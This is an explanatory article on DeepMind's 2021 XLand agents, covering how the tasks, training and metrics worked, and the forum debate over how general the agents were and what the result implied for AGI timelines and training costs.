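# Reactions to DeepMind's XLand agents as evidence on generality and AGI timelines

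## What DeepMind built and reported in July 2021

XLand is a simulated 3D environment that DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company, built to train game-playing agents. Software generates its worlds and games in enormous numbers. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, July 2021) reported that agents trained in XLand could score in games they had never played. The claim in the title set off an argument about whether the agents had general ability in any strong sense, and whether the result should change timelines, meaning estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI loosely means AI with the breadth of human ability, though the people arguing did not all use the term the same way.

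Most of the argument took place on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites that share a codebase and a database. LessWrong is a discussion forum with a long-standing interest in AI. Its team launched the smaller Alignment Forum in 2018 for researchers working on alignment, the problem of making powerful AI systems act in line with human values. According to the Alignment Forum's guide, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, only some 50 to 100 members could post there without review. Other people submitted their work for review or posted it on LessWrong, where a member could promote a good post to the Alignment Forum.

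XLand's agents learned by reinforcement learning. An agent receives an observation, chooses an action, and sometimes receives a numerical reward. At first it acts at random. The training algorithm makes actions that preceded high reward more likely and other actions less likely. Over many repetitions, this improves the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. In the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network.

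By 2021 this method had produced excellent players of Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2, each trained on a single game. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used a single algorithm, DeepMind's AlphaZero, to reach superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go, starting from only the rules. However, they trained a separate copy for each game, and according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

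DeepMind's announcement, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), presented XLand as a way past this problem. It attributed the problem to a shortage of data, where each data point is a whole task. An agent that has only had one goal gets no practice at pursuing others, so DeepMind built a system that generates tasks.

### How an XLand task fits together

A task has three parts: a world, a game, and the policies of the other players. The world is a walled landscape of tiles at different heights, some of them ramps, with cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple and yellow. Two or three players usually share it. Each carries a gadget that either freezes an object in place for five seconds or removes an object or a player for three seconds and then returns it to its starting point. A program assembles all this from random choices. Stooke and colleagues estimate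 that a landscape of nine by nine tiles has more than 10^16 possible layouts.

The game consists of a goal for each player. Goals are built from 212 predicates, each of which is either true or false at a given moment. A predicate applies one of four relations (near, on, see, hold) to objects, players or coloured floors. "Near" means within one metre. Every goal is one or more options joined by "or", and each option is a set of predicates joined by "and". For example, a goal could be "hold a purple sphere and be near a yellow sphere, or see the opponent and be near a black cube". Any predicate can also be negated.

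Reward follows mechanically from this. Write φ(i, j) for predicate j of option i, with the value 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false. Then at each timestep

reward = max over options i of [ min over predicates j of φ(i, j) ].

The inner minimum is 1 only if every predicate in the option holds, and the outer maximum is 1 if at least one option holds. A player therefore earns 1 for every timestep in which its goal holds and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 900 timesteps, about two minutes in real time, so no score can exceed 900.

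Hide and seek takes two predicates, see(me, opponent) for the seeker and not(see(opponent, me)) for the hider. At each timestep, the seeker earns a point if the hider is in view and the hider earns one otherwise, so their scores always add up to 900. A seeker who keeps the hider in view for 600 timesteps gets 600, and the hider gets 300. Neither goal includes chasing or taking cover. What the players need to do in the two-minute game depends on the rest of the task, such as whether they are in an open room or a maze of ramps, and whether the opponent ever moves.

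The agent receives only a small colour image from its own point of view (72 by 96 pixels), a few readings about its movement and whatever it is holding, and its own goal. It does not see the other players' goals. It also does not see its reward, so during a test it has to work out from the image whether it has succeeded.

The agents never read English. In the technical appendix, each goal is a six-by-six grid of 1s, 0s and −1s, which mark the predicates each option contains and whether they are negated, alongside a second grid of codes that identify the predicates. The agents can take in only goals that fit this format. DeepMind's statement in its announcement that players "receive a text description of their goal" could therefore mislead.

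### How the agents trained

Training had several layers, the lowest of which was an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusted one agent's network. The network's design was less ordinary. A visual part processed the image and passed the result to a recurrent part, which carried a memory between timesteps and so built up a summary of the episode so far. This summary did not take the goal into account. A small side network used it to guess which of the goal's predicates were true at that moment, and the simulator supplied the right answers during training.

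The goal-attention module, which Stooke and colleagues call GOAT, then picks out the parts of the summary that bear on the goal. It does this once for the whole goal and once for each option alone, and it estimates how much reward would follow for each version. The network then blends the versions, giving the most weight to the one with the highest estimate. It does so because an "or" goal can never be worth less than its best option. A player who can earn 400 when the goal is "hold the purple sphere" can earn at least 400 when the goal is "hold the purple sphere or hold the yellow sphere" by ignoring the second half. The designers built this fact into the network, so some of the agents' skill at choosing between options comes from the design rather than from experience.

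The next layer, dynamic task generation, chose what the agent practised on. Most random tasks are useless for learning. If a task is too hard the agent never scores and has nothing to learn from, and if it is too easy there is nothing left to learn. Before admitting a task, the system therefore played it ten times with the agent and ten times with a control player that pressed buttons at random. The task had to pass three filters:

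- The agent does not already do well at it.
- The agent reliably does better than the random player.
- The random player does badly.

The thresholds were adjustable. In one example, the first filter removes any task in which the agent scores more than 450 points in any of its ten episodes. The second keeps only tasks in which the agent beats the random player by at least 2 points in all ten, and the third removes any task in which the random player averages 5 or more. As the agent improves, tasks that were too hard start to pass the second filter and tasks it has mastered start to fail the first, so the difficulty rises without anyone sorting the tasks by hand. During training, the admitted tasks came to have stronger opponents, more direct competition and fewer options to choose from.

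Thresholds that help an agent early in training may hold it back later, so the researchers used population-based training to set and adjust them. They trained several agents in parallel, each with its own thresholds, and every 100 million timesteps the system compared them on a set of validation tasks. If one agent was at least as good as another across a range of measures and clearly better overall, the system replaced the weaker agent's network and settings with copies of the stronger agent's. It then made small random changes to the copy, such as raising or lowering the learning rate by a factor of 1.2.

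The outermost layer of training was a sequence of five generations, each starting with fresh networks. From the second generation on, new agents partly imitated the best agent of the previous generation for their first 4 billion timesteps, then continued learning without imitation. The best agent of each generation also joined the pool of opponents and partners for later generations.

The first two generations of agents trained on an altered reward, earning a point each time they achieved the goal and each time they undid it. The ordinary reward gives an agent a reason to leave things alone once it might be scoring, whereas the altered one pushed the early agents to keep moving about and handling objects. The researchers returned to the ordinary reward from the third generation on.

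DeepMind reported that each agent in the final generation played roughly 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million different tasks and 200 billion timesteps. At 900 timesteps to two minutes, that is about 845 years of continuous play. It is still a tiny sample of what XLand can generate. Stooke and colleagues calculate that there are more than 10^37 different two-player games with three options of three predicates each. A great many of these must be near copies of one another, since two games count as different if they give different rewards in even a single situation.

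### What the researchers measured

Raw points are a poor measure of ability because achievable scores vary between tasks. A perfect player might collect 850 points in one task, while 40 might be excellent in another where the objects are far away and the opponent is strong. An average over tasks would mostly reflect those with high achievable scores, and would hide total failures, which the researchers particularly wanted to avoid.

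The researchers used two measures instead. Participation is the share of tasks in which the agent gets any reward. The normalised score is the agent's score divided by an estimate of the best score that trained agents can reach. An agent that scores 300 where the estimate is 600 gets 50%, and one that scores 44 where the estimate is 40 gets 110%. The researchers then took percentiles of the normalised scores. The 10th percentile shows how the agent does near the bottom of its range, and the 50th is the median.

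Take two invented agents on eleven tasks:

| Agent | Normalised scores, worst to best (%) | Participation | 10th percentile | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0, 5, 40, 60, 80, 90, 100, 105, 110, 115, 120 | 10 of 11 | 5% | 90% | 75% |
| Specialist | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 200, 200, 200, 200, 200 | 5 of 11 | 0% | 0% | 91% |

The specialist has the higher mean score but loses under DeepMind's rule, which ranks one agent above another only if the first is at least as good at every percentile from 0 to 50 and strictly better at one or more. DeepMind deliberately excluded performance above the 50th percentile to favour breadth.

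For the main test, the researchers generated 1,678 pairs of a world and a game and combined each pair with seven different co-players, making 11,746 tasks. The co-players included one that never moved, one that acted at random, and several agents from earlier phases of the project. The researchers held these tasks out of training, and the agents attempted them zero-shot, with no further practice. A separate set of 42 hand-designed tasks included hide and seek and capture the flag. During training, the system rejected any game that matched a test game, even after a swap of colours, and any world that matched a test world. This separation was stricter than in earlier game-playing work, where training and test usually shared the same goal. But as the appendix describes it, the rule excluded only matches, so a training goal could differ from a test goal by a single predicate, and both always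 drew on the same 212 predicates.

### The results

The final agent reached 95% participation, a normalised score of 82% at the 10th percentile, and 112% at the median. (The chart in the announcement shows 94% and 110% for the first and last of these, a gap too small to affect anything.)

Stooke and colleagues examined the test tasks in which the agent never scored and concluded that a human could not have scored in them either. Nearly all required the agent to make another player hold an object or stand on a particular floor, which it could not force. In one, a fault in the physics simulation had put the object out of reach. The agent scored in every other test task. The much-repeated statement that it scored in all humanly solvable tasks therefore depends on the researchers' inspection of the failures.

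The statement is also weaker than it sounds, because participation requires reward in only one of 900 timesteps. The researchers removed goals that always hold or never hold, but many of the remaining goals can be met by accident. For example, a player told not to be near the yellow sphere may collect reward by standing still. Results from earlier generations show that participation can rise well before competence does. After two generations, the best agent had 91% participation, but its 10th-percentile score was 23% and its median was 79%. Three more generations raised participation by four points and the 10th-percentile score by 59 points.

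The 82% figure is more informative because the final agent got at least that share of the estimated best score on nine tasks in ten. Its competence therefore did not depend on a subset of easy games.

Scores such as 82% and 112% are measured against the researchers' estimate of the best result that a mixture of their reference agents could guarantee in each game (in game theory, the value at a Nash equilibrium). On the test set, these reference agents were the same fixed group of pretrained players that served as co-players, and some had trained only on simplified versions of the tasks. An agent can score above 100% by outperforming them. A median of 112% means that on a typical task the final agent outscored DeepMind's own earlier agents by about an eighth. The estimate doesn't use human scores or the true maximum, which nobody knows for most tasks.

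The final agent's normalised scores were highest on competitive games, on goals with many predicates, and on goals that involve bringing two objects together. Stooke and colleagues take this as a sign that their method helps most on the hardest tasks. The scores could equally be high because the reference agents were weakest on those tasks.

### Which parts of the method mattered

To find out which components mattered, the researchers ran ablations, in which they removed one component and trained again. They used a setup like that of the third generation, not the final agent's, and trained for 20 billion timesteps, a tenth of the final agent's experience. They compared scores at the 10th percentile.

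Replacing population-based training with eight agents trained on fixed settings reduced the best agent's performance by about 20%. When DeepMind also replaced GOAT with a simpler network, performance fell by roughly another 30%. Removing only dynamic task generation reduced performance by about 65%.

In a separate experiment with agents trained from scratch, dynamic task generation and the altered early reward together brought participation to 84% after 16 billion timesteps. Without either, the agents learned nothing useful. The generations also helped, though only one comparison supports this. The researchers kept training the fourth generation after the fifth had begun, and the fifth still performed better for the same amount of training.

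The choice of practice tasks thus made the largest difference, much larger than that of the specialised network. Because the runs were short, they do not show how much of the 65% an agent without the filters would have made up over the full 200 billion timesteps.

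## Did the agents show general ability? The dispute of July and August 2021

TechTalks' *Is DeepMind's new reinforcement learning system a step toward general AI?* (2021) appeared on 2 August, six days after DeepMind's announcement. Readers on LessWrong were already arguing about that question. Much of their evidence came from the 42 hand-designed tasks, because the challenge in each is easier to identify than in many of the software-generated tasks that made up the main test set. Many of the hand-designed tasks are also ones the generator would not normally produce.

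### What the agents did in the hand-designed tasks

The final agent earned reward in 36 of the 42 tasks. It averaged 585 points out of a possible 900, or 65%. In one task, it had to keep a sphere from reaching the bottom of a slope without holding the sphere. The best fourth-generation agent lifted the sphere and dropped it, scoring only while it fell. The final agent threw the sphere up the slope and blocked it with its body, often pinning it against a wall for the rest of the episode. As the hider in hide and seek, the final agent often went up a ramp and kept to the far side of a platform, so the seeker had to go round.

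Three of the six failures required the agent to steer another player. In two of these, the other player was programmed to follow the agent, so the agent only had to walk to a particular floor. But the agent could not see the other player's goal, and it failed to discover by moving and watching that the other player would follow it.

The other three tasks the agent failed were reaching a cube that it could see but had no direct route to, crossing a wide gap, and climbing to a higher floor using loose objects. In the second, the agent fell into the gap and stayed there. In every training world, a player could get out of any place it reached. The agent did score in a version with a narrower gap.

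Stooke and colleagues also described individual episodes. In one, a purple pyramid stood on an upper floor with no ramp leading to it, a layout the world generator never produced in training. The agent moved around looking for a way up and then began throwing objects about. After about five seconds, a slab landed with one end resting on the upper floor. The agent froze it in place with its gadget, walked up it and reached the pyramid.

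In another episode, the agent had to put a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one without putting the black and yellow cubes near each other. The solution is a row with the purple cube in the middle. The agent first brought all three together, looked at them, and rearranged them repeatedly. After about 50 seconds, it reached a correct arrangement by chance, inspected it and stopped. Its internal estimate of future reward stayed low even then, so it does not seem to have detected its success with confidence.

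### Tool use or luck

The ramp result most impressed one LessWrong user, who asked whether the agents had really learned to use tools or whether DeepMind had picked a lucky episode. The user noted that DeepMind's video showed several such climbs. Someone replied that the paper's list of failures includes tasks that need more than one ramp, and guessed that the agent could sometimes build one ramp but not several.

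That guess fits the evidence, but Stooke and colleagues give no success rate, so "sometimes" could mean almost any frequency. The only task in their list that requires climbing with objects is one of the six in which the agent never scored, so the successful climb must have come from another world. They also suggest a less impressive explanation, that the agent may just throw things when it has nothing better to try. DeepMind conceded in its announcement that such behaviours often look accidental, but said they occur consistently.

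The episode is decent evidence that the agent can use a ramp once it has one, but it leaves open whether the agent set out to build one. A useful test would have compared how often the agent climbed up with how often a control player did so by throwing objects and firing the gadget at random.

### Fine-tuning

The researchers also fine-tuned the final agent on some of the hand-designed tasks, for 100 million timesteps each. That is about half an hour of computing, and a two-thousandth of the experience the agent already had. They left out population-based training and dynamic task generation. Average scores, as a share of the 900-point ceiling, were:

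| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| New agent, trained from scratch for 100 million timesteps | 9% |
| Final agent, zero-shot | 39% |
| Final agent, fine-tuned for 100 million timesteps | 77% |

The new agent earned nothing on most of the tasks. The final agent had averaged 65% over all 42 tasks, so the ones chosen here were harder for it than usual. Stooke and colleagues also report an average improvement of 340%, although the average score only about doubled. The 340% is presumably the average of each task's percentage gain, which gives great weight to tasks with very low starting scores.

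The best evidence for fine-tuning comes from one of the failures. The agent had never scored in the easier version of the follower task, but after half an hour of practice it reliably led the other player to the right floor. The comparison with the new agent leaves out the 200 billion timesteps of earlier training, so it shows that this training helps with later tasks, but not that the total training needed is small. All of these tasks were also still in XLand, with the same body, controls and physics.

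### What "never seen" meant

DeepMind excluded hide and seek from training, but the agents played it well. To track how this skill developed, the researchers saved 13 copies of the final agent at different points in its training and played every copy against every other in 1,000 worlds. Later copies were better at both hiding and seeking.

However, training included much of what the game consists of. Stooke and colleagues point out that the agents had played games in which their own goal was to see the other player while the other player had a different goal. DeepMind's rule excluded the pair of goals from training, not each goal separately. Since an agent never sees its opponent's goal, a seeker in the test could receive exactly the same instruction as in training. Only the opponent's behavior was new to it.

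That is still generalisation, because an opponent that hides is harder to keep in view than one busy with a cube. But "never seen hide and seek" suggests that the agents generalised further than they did. The upper floor without a ramp was further from training, and so was an experiment in which the researchers changed the agent's goal partway through an episode, which had never happened in training. On 500 simple tasks with an idle co-player, the agent scored almost exactly as well after the change as it did when the researchers wiped its memory and let it start afresh.

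### Physics, logic and planning

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who writes about AI timelines, posted DeepMind's announcement on LessWrong. A commenter on the post called the work interesting but listed three limits to its generality.

The commenter's first complaint was that XLand's physics never changes, so the agents were general only over layouts and goals. Picking up new physics zero-shot, the commenter argued, would have been an enormous advance. Kokotajlo didn't see the problem, since humans and their ancestors also evolved under one set of physical laws and never had to cope with another. Kokotajlo also thought an AI could be dangerous without working out the laws of physics or controlling robots.

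The commenter answered that the paper's novelty lay in agents doing new tasks without vast amounts of practice on them. Judging that requires separating what was new in the tests from what the agents had encountered repeatedly, which included the physics. The commenter added that humans do not get all their knowledge of physics from evolution, since a Bronze Age blacksmith knew a great deal about metals that did not come from genes. The commenter also argued that a dangerous AI would need to model unfamiliar parts of the world, including human behaviour and societies, and counted this as physics in a broad sense.

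The commenter was right about what the experiment measured. The agents were trained and tested under the same physics, so the results cannot show whether they could have learned a different one. Kokotajlo's reply is more about whether that matters for danger, which the experiment did not address. The agents' failure at the chasm is a small warning, though, because the physics there was unchanged and only a single regularity of their training worlds no longer held.

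The commenter next pointed out that the goals are limited to propositional logic, which joins fixed statements with "and", "or" and "not". First-order logic adds variables and expressions such as "every" and "some", so one statement can cover any number of objects. Kokotajlo agreed that first-order goals would have been a bigger deal, though not by much, and proposed a bet. Kokotajlo expected the agents to do decently if DeepMind retrained them with networks ten times larger, for ten times as long, in a version of XLand that supported first-order logic. The commenter was tempted, but thought the bet would be hard to define precisely and impossible to settle unless DeepMind ran that experiment.

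The paper confirms the limit, which is tighter than the commenter described. Reward depends only on the present state of the world, so no goal can require one thing to happen before another. None of the 212 predicates refers to slabs, so the agents could use slabs but could never receive a goal about one. Some readers of the announcement missed how restricted the goals were. One welcomed the "text descriptions" as a step towards agents that follow human instructions. Another argued that numerical codes are no worse than text, since language models also receive their text as codes. Language models do, but their codes can represent any sentence, while XLand's can only select from a fixed list of relations.

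The commenter's last complaint was that, on some tasks, the agent seemed to try vaguely relevant things at random until one worked. It could recognise success, which the commenter called relatively easy (XLand's own hand-written code does it), but it was less able to come up with an efficient plan. Kokotajlo accepted that the agents did not exactly seem smart and that they followed fairly simple strategies, but thought the strategies looked human-like and could easily imagine them improving smoothly with larger networks and longer, more varied training.

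Another commenter thought the trial and error was itself the impressive part. An agent has to apply it to the right objects, fall back on it only when it has no better idea, and stop as soon as something works. This is fairly hard for deep reinforcement learning agents to learn.

The three-cube episode partly supports both commenters. The agent stopped at the right moment without ever seeing its reward, and the researchers could tell from the network's internal activity, with at least 80% accuracy, whether it was in a rewarding state. But it reached that state by reshuffling, and other tasks also suggest weak planning. In a version of rock-paper-scissors played with coloured spheres, the opponent always went for the yellow sphere, which purple beats. The final agent usually took the yellow sphere from the opponent and held on to it instead of looking for the purple one. This earned points,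 but going for the purple sphere would have been simpler.

### Shah's argument from diversity

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, gave a more general account of where the agents would succeed and fail. In Shah's view, a model handles changes in a feature of its tasks if, and only if, that feature varied during training. An agent trained only to go to yellow pyramids can succeed with a rule about yellow pyramids, but one trained with pyramids of many colours has to learn a rule that works for colour in general. Shah offered this as a rough first approximation.

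XLand varied both the worlds and the goals, and its agents handled new ones of a similar kind. Shah contrasted them with the agents in OpenAI's earlier hide-and-seek project. Those agents always had the same objective, their worlds varied much less, and most of the variety came from fewer than ten strategies that emerged as they competed. They could not adapt quickly to new tasks with fine-tuning. Shah added that image-recognition models also become more robust when trained on larger and more diverse data.

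Two predictions followed: the XLand agents would not generalise to goals that the predicate language cannot express, and they would not work in any environment outside XLand unless it looked very similar. Shah thought the agents had learned general strategies for a specific class of games, rather than "general strategies for problem solving" that would carry over elsewhere with a little fine-tuning.

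Shah's example of an inexpressible goal, "move all the pyramids near each other", is weaker than it looks. As Shah noted, the agents cannot understand the word "all" because they have never encountered it. But in a world with one pyramid of each colour, the same goal is just three "near" predicates joined by "and", and all three are on DeepMind's list. The final agent also scored in a cooperative hand-designed task that required bringing five particular objects together. "Hold the sphere, then hold the cube" would have been a better example, since no combination of predicates can express the order.

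The failures in the paper fit Shah's account well. Training worlds never varied in whether a player could get trapped, and the agents walked into a trap. The improvised ramp fits less neatly, because every training world was accessible without one. But it may be less of an exception than it seems, since the agents had plenty of practice with ramps, thrown objects and the freezing gadget, and needed only one lucky throw to combine them.

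Shah found the research interesting and impressive, and thought the same techniques might produce economically useful agents in broader, more realistic domains. Shah's warning was for newsletter readers, who Shah expected to change their views more than the evidence justified and to conclude that AI could now do general planning. A commenter strongly agreed, but wanted the progress recognised too. In 2017, people were impressed by an agent that learned ten games and lost some performance when it had to generalise. By the commenter's count, XLand's agents generalised over a few million related games, which the commenter saw as a big step up from ten but still a fair way from general problem-solving.

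The commenter who had praised the agents' trial and error expected more transfer than Shah did. The commenter thought that the agents already had fairly advanced strategies, and that learning to apply them in another simulated physical environment would probably be easier than starting from nothing. DeepMind had not run the experiment that would test these opposite predictions. The fine-tuning results are encouraging for the commenter's view, but they all come from the kind of environment in which Shah also expected the agents to do well.

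Another commenter, who had worked on smaller reinforcement learning systems, doubted that the method could reach realistic domains at a reasonable cost. It would need increasingly realistic simulated worlds, which are hard to build, and agents are good at exploiting flaws in simulated physics. Large teams had needed years to make simulators good enough for training even self-driving cars, a much narrower problem.

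### How much the designers had built in

On 20 August, the pseudonymous LessWrong user 1a3orn published a long explanation of the paper. In an excerpt on the blog *What I Read* (2021), 1a3orn calls the result "an entirely unprecedented level of generality for a reinforcement-learning agent", partly because XLand tested agents on new goals as well as new levels. ProcGen, an earlier set of video games from OpenAI, tested agents only on new levels, and agents that had mastered hundreds of levels often did very badly on the next one.

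Even so, 1a3orn judged the agents "probably significantly stupider than a mouse", though still among the smartest artificial agents anyone had made. A human could easily do the tasks the agents failed, but those tasks were very different from the training worlds, and 1a3orn strongly suspected that training on a slightly broader set of worlds, including some that required ramps, would fix most of the failures. The agent learned the follower task in half an hour, which gives this view some support.

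The more serious criticism was that the designers had built some of the apparent intelligence into the network. The network accepts goals only as options joined by "or", so 1a3orn objected that it could not handle a goal such as "(A or B) and (C or D)". A reader pointed out that one can rewrite this goal in the permitted form by listing every pairing that satisfies it, such as "A and C", as a separate option. Another reader replied that the rewritten goal is longer and has a very regular pattern, which randomly generated goals would almost never match. It also has four options, and DeepMind's generated games had at most three.

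1a3orn conceded the equivalence but still objected that the network does not have to learn what "or" means, because the goal-attention module handles each option separately. The objection applies to one of DeepMind's showcase episodes, in which the agent was carrying a black pyramid towards an orange floor, saw a yellow sphere, and took the pyramid there instead, which satisfied another of its options. DeepMind had designed the module to make the kind of comparison behind this apparent change of mind.

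The same applies to the experiment with changing goals. The network's memory doesn't depend on the goal, so it remains just as useful when the goal changes. Stooke and colleagues themselves suggest that this design is arguably why the agent adapts so easily. The agent still had to learn what each option was worth and how to pursue it, but neither result is good evidence that flexibility emerged from varied experience alone.

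1a3orn also objected that, during training, the network received information from the simulator about which of its goal's predicates were true. "This feels like cheating to me", 1a3orn wrote, adding that it would be impossible with a sufficiently expressive goal language. The objection weakens the defence of trial and error, because an agent has to recognise success to know when to stop, and the simulator's information trained the network in something very close to that. None of DeepMind's ablations removed this information on its own, so how much it helped the agents is unknown.

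## What the result was taken to mean for timelines in 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo first commented, before reading the paper, that the result was "a somewhat big deal" and what Kokotajlo would have predicted, "but that's scary, given my timelines". The economics blog Marginal Revolution relayed the remark in *A Step Closer to General AI* (2021). After reading the paper, Kokotajlo added a stronger claim, that the agents were "the GPT-1 of agent/goal-directed AGI" and that two more papers and a few more orders of magnitude of computing power would bring the equivalent of GPT-3.

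GPT-1 and GPT-3 are language models from OpenAI. GPT-1, released in 2018, showed that a network could learn a lot about language just by predicting text, but it needed fine-tuning for most tasks. GPT-3, which came two years and two papers later, used the same basic method on a far larger scale and could attempt many new tasks after reading a few examples.

Kokotajlo used "AGI" in an unusually weak sense, for any AI that can act and think across a very wide range of domains, however badly. Human-level AGI was a separate and much higher standard, requiring roughly human competence over a roughly human range. By these definitions GPT-3 was already AGI, though nowhere near human level, but it lacked goal-directed behaviour. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo was goal-directed but narrow. The XLand agents were both general and goal-directed, and Kokotajlo called them "extremely crappy agenty AGI" because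 their range was small and they weren't very competent even within it.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum wanted to keep the term for systems that can also reason abstractly and learn from a single example. That dispute is mostly about words. Kokotajlo's substantive claim was that researchers now knew how to train one system with the abilities of both GPT-3 and the game-playing agents. He thought the open question was how much time and money it would take to reach human level from there.

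### What the forecast assumed

The forecast could come true only if the XLand agents were a real proof of concept, their abilities kept growing smoothly with scale, and someone was willing to pay to scale them up.

The XLand agents were a proof of concept that one network can pursue many unfamiliar goals in a simulated world. If Rohin Shah was right that their strategies applied only to one class of games, they had not shown that the method would produce agents for anything else. GPT-1 had an advantage here, because its training text already covered most subjects people write about. Its successors could become broader by training on more text, whereas a larger network trained in XLand would still learn only from XLand.

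Kokotajlo based much of his case for smooth growth on the record of language models. One commenter argued that AGI would first require an understanding of how the brain encodes information, and that infants could not learn a language without some innate encoding. Kokotajlo replied that researchers would find AGI by brute-force search rather than design it, because training a neural network is a search through possible circuits for one that works. GPT-3 began as a blank slate and learned to translate between English and Chinese just from reading.

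This is a good reply to the claim about innate structure, but its evidence is about text. By 2020, researchers had measured how language models' errors fall as model size, data and compute increase. The XLand paper's curves show scores rising with more training and over successive generations, but it has no such curve for network size. 1a3orn, who wrote the long explanation of the paper, very strongly expected more scale to bring further progress, but also thought that readers would judge the shape of the rest of the curve by their existing theories.

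### What the training cost

The paper gave no total for compute or money, so Kokotajlo asked LessWrong for estimates and attempted one. The fine-tuning experiment supplied the speed: 100 million timesteps took about 30 minutes. At that rate, the final generation's 200 billion timesteps took 1,000 hours, or about 41 days. Each agent used eight TPUv3s, a type of AI processor made by Google, which Kokotajlo priced at $5,000 a month for the eight. With 30 agents in the population, the last generation would have cost

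$5,000 per month × 1.3 months × 30 agents = $195,000.

Kokotajlo guessed half a million dollars for all five generations, about a tenth of what Kokotajlo had expected.

Kokotajlo's population figure of 30 was a guess, since he could not find the number in the paper. He had heard from Michael Dennis, a reinforcement learning researcher, that more than one or two dozen agents was unlikely because extra ones add little. The number could have been even lower, since DeepMind's ablation of population-based training used eight agents and a fair comparison would need a population of similar size.

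The hardware figures were less certain. Kokotajlo had assumed about 10^14 operations per second for an agent's processors. A commenter objected that this was the speed of a single chip, and that "eight TPUv3s" probably meant eight boards with four chips each. The number of chips also affects the estimated cost. Lennart Heim, who studies the computing behind AI, used a list price of $2 per chip-hour when costing a later DeepMind system. The five generations took about 390 billion timesteps per agent, or 1,950 hours. At Heim's price, training 30 agents would have cost about $940,000 if each used eight chips and $3.7 million if each used eight boards. DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company and presumably paid less than list price, but neither estimate includes salaries, failed runs or the work of building XLand.

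A commenter comparing 108 machine learning systems later passed on two more careful estimates. Marius Hobbhahn put the network at 3.5 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Anson Ho estimated the total number of operations in training:

8 TPUs × 4.2 × 10^14 operations per second × 0.1 × 32 agents × 7.3 × 10^6 seconds = 7.8 × 10^22.

The 0.1 is the share of the processors' top speed that Ho assumed the training achieved. The 32 is another guess, this one at the population size, taken from the paper that introduced population-based training. With eight agents, the total falls to about 2 × 10^22. With the one-third utilisation that other estimators often assumed, it rises to about 2.6 × 10^23. If the hardware figure in the XLand paper refers to chips and not boards, the total falls by roughly a factor of four.

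Hobbhahn's parameter count also showed that an early comparison with animals was wrong. Kokotajlo had calculated that each timestep took about 2 billion operations, and inferred that the network was about the size of GPT-2, or of a rat's brain. One reader replied that the agents were closer to guppies, because parameters correspond more closely to synapses, the connections between neurons, than to neurons. With 3.5 million parameters, the agents had fewer parameters than a fruit fly has synapses. Kokotajlo's inference failed because a network that processes images applies the same parameters at many points in each image, so it performs far more operations than its size suggests.

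### Whether the GPT-1 comparison holds

OpenAI published training figures for both language models, which allow a direct check:

| System | Parameters | Operations in training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | 117 million | about 8 × 10^19 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | about 3.1 × 10^23 |
| XLand agents (2021) | 3.5 million | about 7.8 × 10^22 |

XLand used far more compute than GPT-1, although Kokotajlo considered it a GPT-1-level result. Ho estimates that DeepMind used more than 900 times as much compute as GPT-1 and about a quarter as much as GPT-3. Even if the population was eight and the paper's figure refers to chips, the project used about 60 times as much as GPT-1.

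That matters for the forecast because compute grew nearly 4,000-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-3. The same growth from XLand would require about 3 × 10^26 operations. At 2021 prices, even a thousandfold increase would cost $500 million starting from Kokotajlo's figure of half a million dollars, or $3.7 billion starting from the $3.7 million figure. Heim estimated that the computing for PaLM, a very large Google language model of 2022, cost a little over $11 million. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would reduce the cost of scaling, but the low price that surprised Kokotajlo was a weaker argument for rapid scaling than it first seemed.

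The XLand network, however, was over thirty times smaller than GPT-1, so DeepMind had plenty of room to enlarge it, and a larger network might have learned more from each timestep. The comparison is still reasonable as a claim about the stage of the research, since the method had shown modest success and nobody had yet pushed it hard. Two less experienced readers of Kokotajlo's post placed XLand a little later in the GPT series. One guessed that it was three-quarters as significant as GPT-3, and the other that it was slightly more significant than GPT-2.

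### Scale, reward and the continuum

Another commenter on Kokotajlo's post wrote that "the blessings of scale strike again". The phrase refers to the scaling hypothesis, which holds that intelligence comes from simple learning algorithms and neural units, given enough size and enough varied experience. People had started to call it dead because no GPT-4 had appeared in the year since GPT-3. The commenter answered that the year had refuted only the "budget scaling hypothesis", and pointed to a series of earlier DeepMind projects that used populations of agents to learn increasingly general tasks.

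XLand supports only part of this hypothesis. Its network was tiny, so it is hardly evidence that size matters, and it did not use an unusual amount of compute. Assuming one-third utilisation, training is estimated to have taken about 2 × 10^23 operations for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II player, and a similar number for XLand. With roughly the same compute, AlphaStar became expert at one game, while XLand's agents became passable at a great many simple ones. The main difference was the variety of the training tasks.

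Another commenter thought the result supported "Reward is Enough", a thesis DeepMind researchers had put forward earlier in 2021. The thesis is that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. The commenter reasoned that DeepMind had obtained general performance by applying existing methods to a simplified version of real physics, so only more real-world data and more compute were missing. But the XLand agents learned from more than reward, since they also had the simulator's hints about predicates and a filtered choice of tasks. Getting the real-world data was also the hardest part of the problem, because nobody had a source of real-world tasks comparable to XLand's generator.

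Scott Alexander used the paper for a more modest argument on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. His post *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* criticised a *Washington Post* article by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu had written that progress in AI concerned narrow tasks and had little to do with AGI, and that people should worry about AI's present harms instead of superintelligence. Alexander's main reply was that present harms are no evidence against future ones. He brought up XLand only in the follow-up, *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, in response to readers who thought a narrow algorithm could never turn into a general intelligence.

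Alexander argued that there is no sharp line between "just an algorithm" and real intelligence. A formula for deciding parole can do only one thing. AlphaZero can learn any of several board games but could not learn to design rockets. XLand's agents can play games that nobody taught them, and Alexander asked where they belonged if every system had to be one or the other. Alexander expected later systems to learn whole fields and careers, and eventually to pursue long-term goals in the world.

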